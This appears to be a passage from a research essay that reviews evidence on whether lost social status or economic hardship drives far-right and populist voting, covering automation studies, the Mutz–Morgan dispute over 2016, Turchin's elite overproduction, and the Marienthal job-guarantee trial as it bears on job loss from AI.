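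The decline could have happened without the men's skills losing value, because women without a college education rose relative to men everywhere. If men place themselves at 6 on average and women at 5, the overall average is 5.5 and the men stand 9% above it. If women then rise to 6, the men are exactly average, even though none of them has changed his answer. Gidron and Hall compare status to a positional good.

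It is also unclear what the ladder question measures. Lewis Anderson (2025), in *Subjective social status and the populist right*, asked 36 British adults to think aloud while answering it. They understood the question in different ways, and he concludes that the answers mix status with economic position, well-being and a good deal of noise. If he is right, Gidron and Hall's finding may partly reflect a tendency for unhappy or poorer people to vote for the populist right.

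*Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (Jacobs and Kayser, 2025) compares people's occupations with their parents' on a four-level scale, instead of using the ladder. The data come from surveys in 11 western European countries between 2002 and 2020, limited to native-born members of the ethnic majority who were over 30.

A lawyer's son who works in a warehouse differs from his colleagues in his childhood as well as in having fallen. The fall is simply the difference between where he started and where he ended up, so an ordinary regression cannot estimate the effects of all three at once. Jacobs and Kayser start from people who stayed at their parents' level. For someone who moved from level i to level j, the expected vote is

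μ_ij = w·μ_ii + (1 − w)·μ_jj,

where μ_ii is the vote of people who started and stayed at level i, μ_jj is the same for level j, and w is the weight of the starting point, which came out at about a third. Any remaining difference between movers and this weighted average is the effect of moving.

Falling one level raised the odds of voting for the far right by about 16%, and falling three levels raised them by 60%. A person with a 10% chance of voting that way would therefore have an 11.4% chance after falling one level and a 15.1% chance after falling three. Rising had no detectable effect, so the far right gains votes even if as many people rise as fall. Similarly, publishing salaries at the University of California upset the low-paid without pleasing the high-paid.

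This is better evidence than the ladder because it doesn't depend on how people interpret a vague question. But a worse job than one's parents had usually pays less and brings less esteem, and the study cannot separate the two.

### Jobs that machines are taking over

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) studies semi-skilled workers in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, whose work is easiest to automate. It uses surveys that followed the same people over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The conference version compares workers who stayed in routine jobs with those who left, giving more weight to workers in each group who otherwise resembled the other group.

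Fear of social decline drove support for conservative and right-wing populist parties more than actual hardship did. The support faded once people left routine work, whether for a better or a worse position. This fits poorly with the simplest account of how lost standing leads to unrest, in which the people who have fallen furthest are the angriest. The pattern suggests that a profession may be most politically volatile while its members still have their jobs but expect to lose them.

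Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured exposure to machines more directly. They did not rely on a worker's current job, because someone now working in a shop may already have lost a factory job to robots. They used data on jobs from before automation to estimate which occupations each person would probably have had without it, then combined this with how easily machines can do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

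Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to automation supported the radical right more, using data from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), also used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to isolate the part of a country's adoption that did not depend on its domestic politics. It found that more exposed people felt worse off, were less satisfied with democracy and thought they had less political influence.

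The link between robots and votes persisted after the researchers controlled for status threat. If robots changed votes only by making people feel lower in rank, controlling for a perfect measure of that feeling would have removed the link. Status surveys are far from perfect, so status may still explain some of the remaining link. But the result gives no reason to think that status is the whole explanation, and lost income and insecurity are obvious alternatives.

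### Status threat or economic interest in 2016

Researchers disputed this more sharply after Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election. Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, used interviews with the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. She found that people who lost income or a job in between moved towards Trump no more than anyone else, which is evidence against the view that hardship drove people to him.

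People moved towards Trump if their desire for some groups to dominate others had grown, or if they now saw the Democratic candidate as further from their own views on trade, immigration or China. For an average voter, the change in the two candidates' positions on trade raised the chance of voting Republican by almost five percentage points, while the growing desire for group dominance added about one. Mutz interprets these shifts as a response to status threat. She argues that white, Christian and male voters feared their groups were losing their place at the top, and that Americans more widely feared China would overtake the United States.

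Morgan (2018) reanalysed her data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*. His main objection is that views about trade and China may reflect people's economic interests. Trump had told working-class voters that they had lost their jobs because of trade deals, and one survey question asked whether China was a threat to "our jobs and security".

The choice of label makes a large difference. White voters without a degree were much more likely than white graduates to favour Trump. Mutz and Morgan both tried to explain this gap with a second survey, taken in 2016. In Mutz's analysis, status threat explained nearly all of the gap and personal finances explained little. The table shows the results when Morgan counts trade and China as economic matters.

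| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in support for Trump, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, religiosity and household income | 24.2 |
| The same, plus economic interests | 7.3 |
| The same, plus economic interests, immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 |
| Age, sex, religiosity and household income, plus status threat | 0.6 |

Morgan calls the contest "probably a tie". He found that only 51 voters in the 2012–2016 survey had switched parties, 26 of them from the Republican to the Democrat. That is too few to support the kind of model Mutz described, and her code ran a simpler one. Models based on change also leave out people whose situation stayed the same. A man who was poor in both years and turned to Trump out of long frustration would not count as evidence that hardship mattered.

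When Morgan looked at changes in how warmly people felt about the candidates, economic measures explained 8.5% of the variation and his status measures explained 3.5%. But most of the 8.5% comes from opinions about the national economy, which people tend to adjust to suit the party they already prefer, so the result is only weak evidence that economic interests mattered more than status.

In her *Response to Morgan* (2018), Mutz cites many studies in which people's own jobs and incomes barely affected their views on trade or immigration, while national pride and racial attitudes mattered a lot. These findings support her labels, though people can also worry about the jobs of friends and neighbours. The political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) cites the exchange as an example of how researchers can disagree about whether the same variable is cultural or economic.

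Neither side tested whether voters thought their skills had lost value. Status threat in Mutz's sense concerns the rank of whole groups, so a white lawyer with a thriving practice could feel it as strongly as a steelworker who had been laid off. Even if Mutz is entirely right about 2016, that would be little evidence that people turn towards a particular candidate because their skills have become obsolete.

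### Whom people blame

A person who has lost standing could blame immigrants, the rich, politicians, a technology company or nobody. Jacobs and Kayser found that people in lower occupations than their parents trusted politicians less, were less satisfied with democracy and worried more that immigration harmed the economy. They were no more likely than others to think immigrants damaged the national culture. This looks more like disappointment with the system than hostility to outsiders.

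By contrast, Gidron and Hall found that people with low felt status were more likely to say that immigrants undermine the national culture. Both findings can be right, because Gidron and Hall measured the level of people's status, while the other study measured how much it had changed. People who have always ranked low may hold such views without having lost status.

Political organisations also influence whom people get angry at. Piero Stanig, one of the three researchers behind the robot study, suspects that exposed workers turned right instead of left partly because trade unions had declined, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. A union could have told a redundant worker to blame the employer. The team was still collecting data to test this when the article appeared.

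People are also more willing to blame others if they think one person's gain is usually another's loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about this belief and about their families over four generations. Those who held this belief more strongly were more supportive of redistribution and of affirmative action for women and racial minorities, but also of tighter limits on immigration.

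This combination appears in both American parties, where zero-sum thinking can turn people against billionaires or foreigners. Harvard Magazine's *Democrats, Republicans, and Zero-Sum Thinking* (2025) reports that zero-sum Democrats were more opposed to immigration than other Democrats, and zero-sum Republicans more in favour of redistribution than other Republicans.

Chinoy and colleagues trace the belief to the experiences of people and their ancestors, including how far the family had risen, whether its members had immigrated, and whether any had been enslaved. Younger Americans hold the belief more strongly than older ones. According to the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), the researchers attribute this to differences in economic growth during childhood and see the belief as a reasonable response to experience.

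AI could weaken or strengthen the belief that one person's gain is another's loss. Fast growth should weaken it, but if wages disappear and families can no longer rise by working, they will learn from experience that others gain at their expense. The belief is true of rank, so people have better grounds for it in a society that cares more about rank and less about material goods. They are mistaken when they apply it to things like trade, where both sides can gain.

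### Marienthal and the choice to withdraw

The Austrian village of Marienthal depended on one textile factory, which shut down in the Great Depression. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes how the villagers lived after most of them lost their jobs. Library loans fell by about half, even though people had much more free time and the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly down the main street and kept stopping. The researchers judged about 70% of families to be resigned and less than a quarter to be unbroken.

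Interest in politics fell too. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper dropped by about 60%, compared with 27% for a lighter, more entertaining paper. Some villagers blamed each other. Anonymous reports of neighbours who worked while drawing benefits roughly tripled, but the number that turned out to be true hardly changed.

So a whole community can lose its work without rebelling. But the researchers studied only one village for a few months, and its apathy that winter does not rule out anger later. Across the border, some unemployed Germans voted for extreme parties. *Climate of Hate* describes an early analysis that found they tended to support the Nazis, but also the Communists, in the 1932 election, and later work that found the pattern in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930. Voting takes much less energy than organising a protest, so people can be resigned in daily life and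 still vote for an extreme party.

Money and organisation may explain much of why some people withdraw and others mobilise. Marienthal's families lived on small benefits that eventually ran out. The routine workers in Kurer's research still had jobs, and *Shrinking and shouting* points out that such workers are numerous and have the means to take part in politics. A lawyer who lost a career to AI but had a comfortable basic income would have more time, energy and practice at argument to bring to politics than a Marienthal weaver had.

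### Educated people without positions

The scientist Peter Turchin thinks that frustrated educated people are more dangerous to a state than poor people are. In *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023), he argues that societies become unstable when they produce more people seeking elite positions than there are positions to fill. He calls this elite overproduction and compares it to a game of musical chairs in which the number of players keeps growing. Some of the losers then use their education, money and connections to lead discontented people against the winners.

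If 150 people train for 100 senior posts, a third of them will miss out. If AI cuts the posts to 60 before anyone changes their plans, 60% will miss out, even though the number of candidates hasn't grown. The problem would shrink if people stopped wanting those posts, or found enough standing in smaller communities and other activities.

Turchin does not claim that disappointed graduates are enough to cause unrest. His political stress index is

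Ψ = M × E × S,

where M is the pressure on ordinary people from falling relative wages and a young, urban population, E is competition within the elite, and S is the weakness of the state's finances and of public trust in it. Because he multiplies the three, a low value for one keeps the index down even when another is high.

His evidence for the United States includes a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings and other violent political events between 1780 and 2010. Violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. In 2010 he forecast in the journal *Nature* that instability would grow over the next decade in the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported in 2020 that demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in all the countries they checked.

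Turchin made his forecast before the unrest, which counts in his favour. But rising unrest is a vague prediction, and the unrest of the 2010s may also have come from the aftermath of a financial crisis and the spread of social media, which makes protests easier to organise. Three peaks are limited evidence for a fifty-year cycle, particularly as the peak expected around 1820 is missing. Turchin also counts very different people as aspirants, from law graduates to multimillionaires, and many of them may never have wanted political power. The historian Daniel Szechi made a more basic objection in *Nature* in 2012, that surviving records contain too little about how most people in the past lived.

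Other research gives the theory mixed support. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, found that civil wars were less likely in countries where more boys attended secondary school. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012), in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, argued that schooling had expanded in Arab countries without enough good jobs to match. They found that people who earned less than their education would predict were more likely to protest. Education may therefore reduce unrest when it leads to good jobs and increase it when it doesn't, but the two studies are hard to compare because one covers civil wars and the other covers protests.

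AI makes the question more urgent, because earlier automation mostly spared graduates. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* examines how technologically vulnerable graduates choose between parties. It describes the danger as redundancy and the loss of a job or income, so it concerns fear for jobs more than lost esteem. The same is true of any study that only scores how many of an occupation's tasks a machine can do. A programmer and a tax clerk could get the same score even if only one of them had built an identity around the work.

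A proper test would be to interview the same people before and after AI takes over much of their work, asking separately how secure they feel and how much others respect them. Granulo and colleagues found that losing out to a robot threatens people's self-worth less than losing out to a person, which gives some reason to expect fear for jobs to matter more than lost respect.

### When to pay people to work

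Governments can help people who mainly fear poverty by giving them money, but people who miss the standing that came with a job may need something else as well. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask whether governments should keep people in work that machines could do more cheaply.

They assume that work uses up time people could otherwise enjoy. They find that as machines produce more and human labour becomes less valuable, it is best to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. They prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that require work. People who value the structure, purpose or identity that a job gives them could keep working for little or no pay.

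The fact that work has non-monetary benefits is therefore not enough to justify a subsidy. Suppose a job produces nothing that anyone would buy, costs the worker 20 in lost leisure, and gives the worker 30 in companionship and purpose. The worker will do it for nothing. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for encouraging work in two situations:

- **Other people benefit.** If the job is worth only 15 to the worker but another 10 to the community, for example through friendships or political stability, it is worth doing, and the worker will need a payment of at least 5 to do it.
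- **Workers misjudge the benefit.** Someone may not realise how much a daily routine helps until it is gone, as seems to have happened to many people in Marienthal.

They add that societies may struggle to agree on how large these benefits are, and they expect that in the long run there will be better ways than jobs to provide them.

This argument is harder to apply to standing. If a job title raises its holder's rank and lowers everyone else's, the harm to others is a reason against a subsidy, much as it is a reason to tax positional spending in Frank's argument. This objection does not apply to recognition that lowers no one else's rank, such as a neighbour's thanks for a repaired bench.

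### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. The trial ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner helped design it and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

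Participants trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the municipality. They earned at least the minimum wage set by collective bargaining. Participation was voluntary, and nobody who completed the training turned down the job.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs, randomly chose which half would start work four months earlier, and compared the two groups before the second began. Those with jobs had higher incomes and felt more secure. They also had more structure to their day, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others. On scales from 0 to 1, the main effects ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65. Physical health and attitudes such as trust and patience hardly changed, which suggests that participants were not just answering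 every question more positively.

The researchers also compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns. The gain in felt status was somewhat larger in this comparison, which suggests that people in the second group already felt better about their position while they waited for a job, perhaps because they had been promised one. But most of the benefits came only after work began, and they largely lasted in later years.

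Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared. If each guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%, but the researchers found no such rise. The employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28%, and participants' incomes rose by as much as the programme cost.

Participants got both money and work, so the trial cannot show which one brought the recognition. In an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, described in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some refugees paid work and others a similar amount of cash without work. Work improved mental well-being much more than cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. These refugees may value a job unusually highly because the law mostly bars them from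 working, but the result makes it less likely that money alone explains the Austrian results.

Neither experiment tested whether jobs make people less angry at politicians or less likely to vote for the far right. Kurer's findings suggest that a job guarantee might come too late to affect votes, because support for populists came from people who feared losing their work, and a guarantee helps people after they have lost it. The waiting group's higher felt status suggests that knowing about the guarantee in advance might reduce that fear, but only if workers thought the guaranteed job would be nearly as respectable as the one they had.

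That is easier to arrange for 62 people in a town where most adults have ordinary jobs. A participant who repairs public benches leaves a group that others look down on and joins the working majority. If half the town had guaranteed jobs and everyone knew that machines could do the work better, having a job would no longer give people higher standing than the unemployed. People might still value the company and the routine, but they would probably start ranking the guaranteed jobs.
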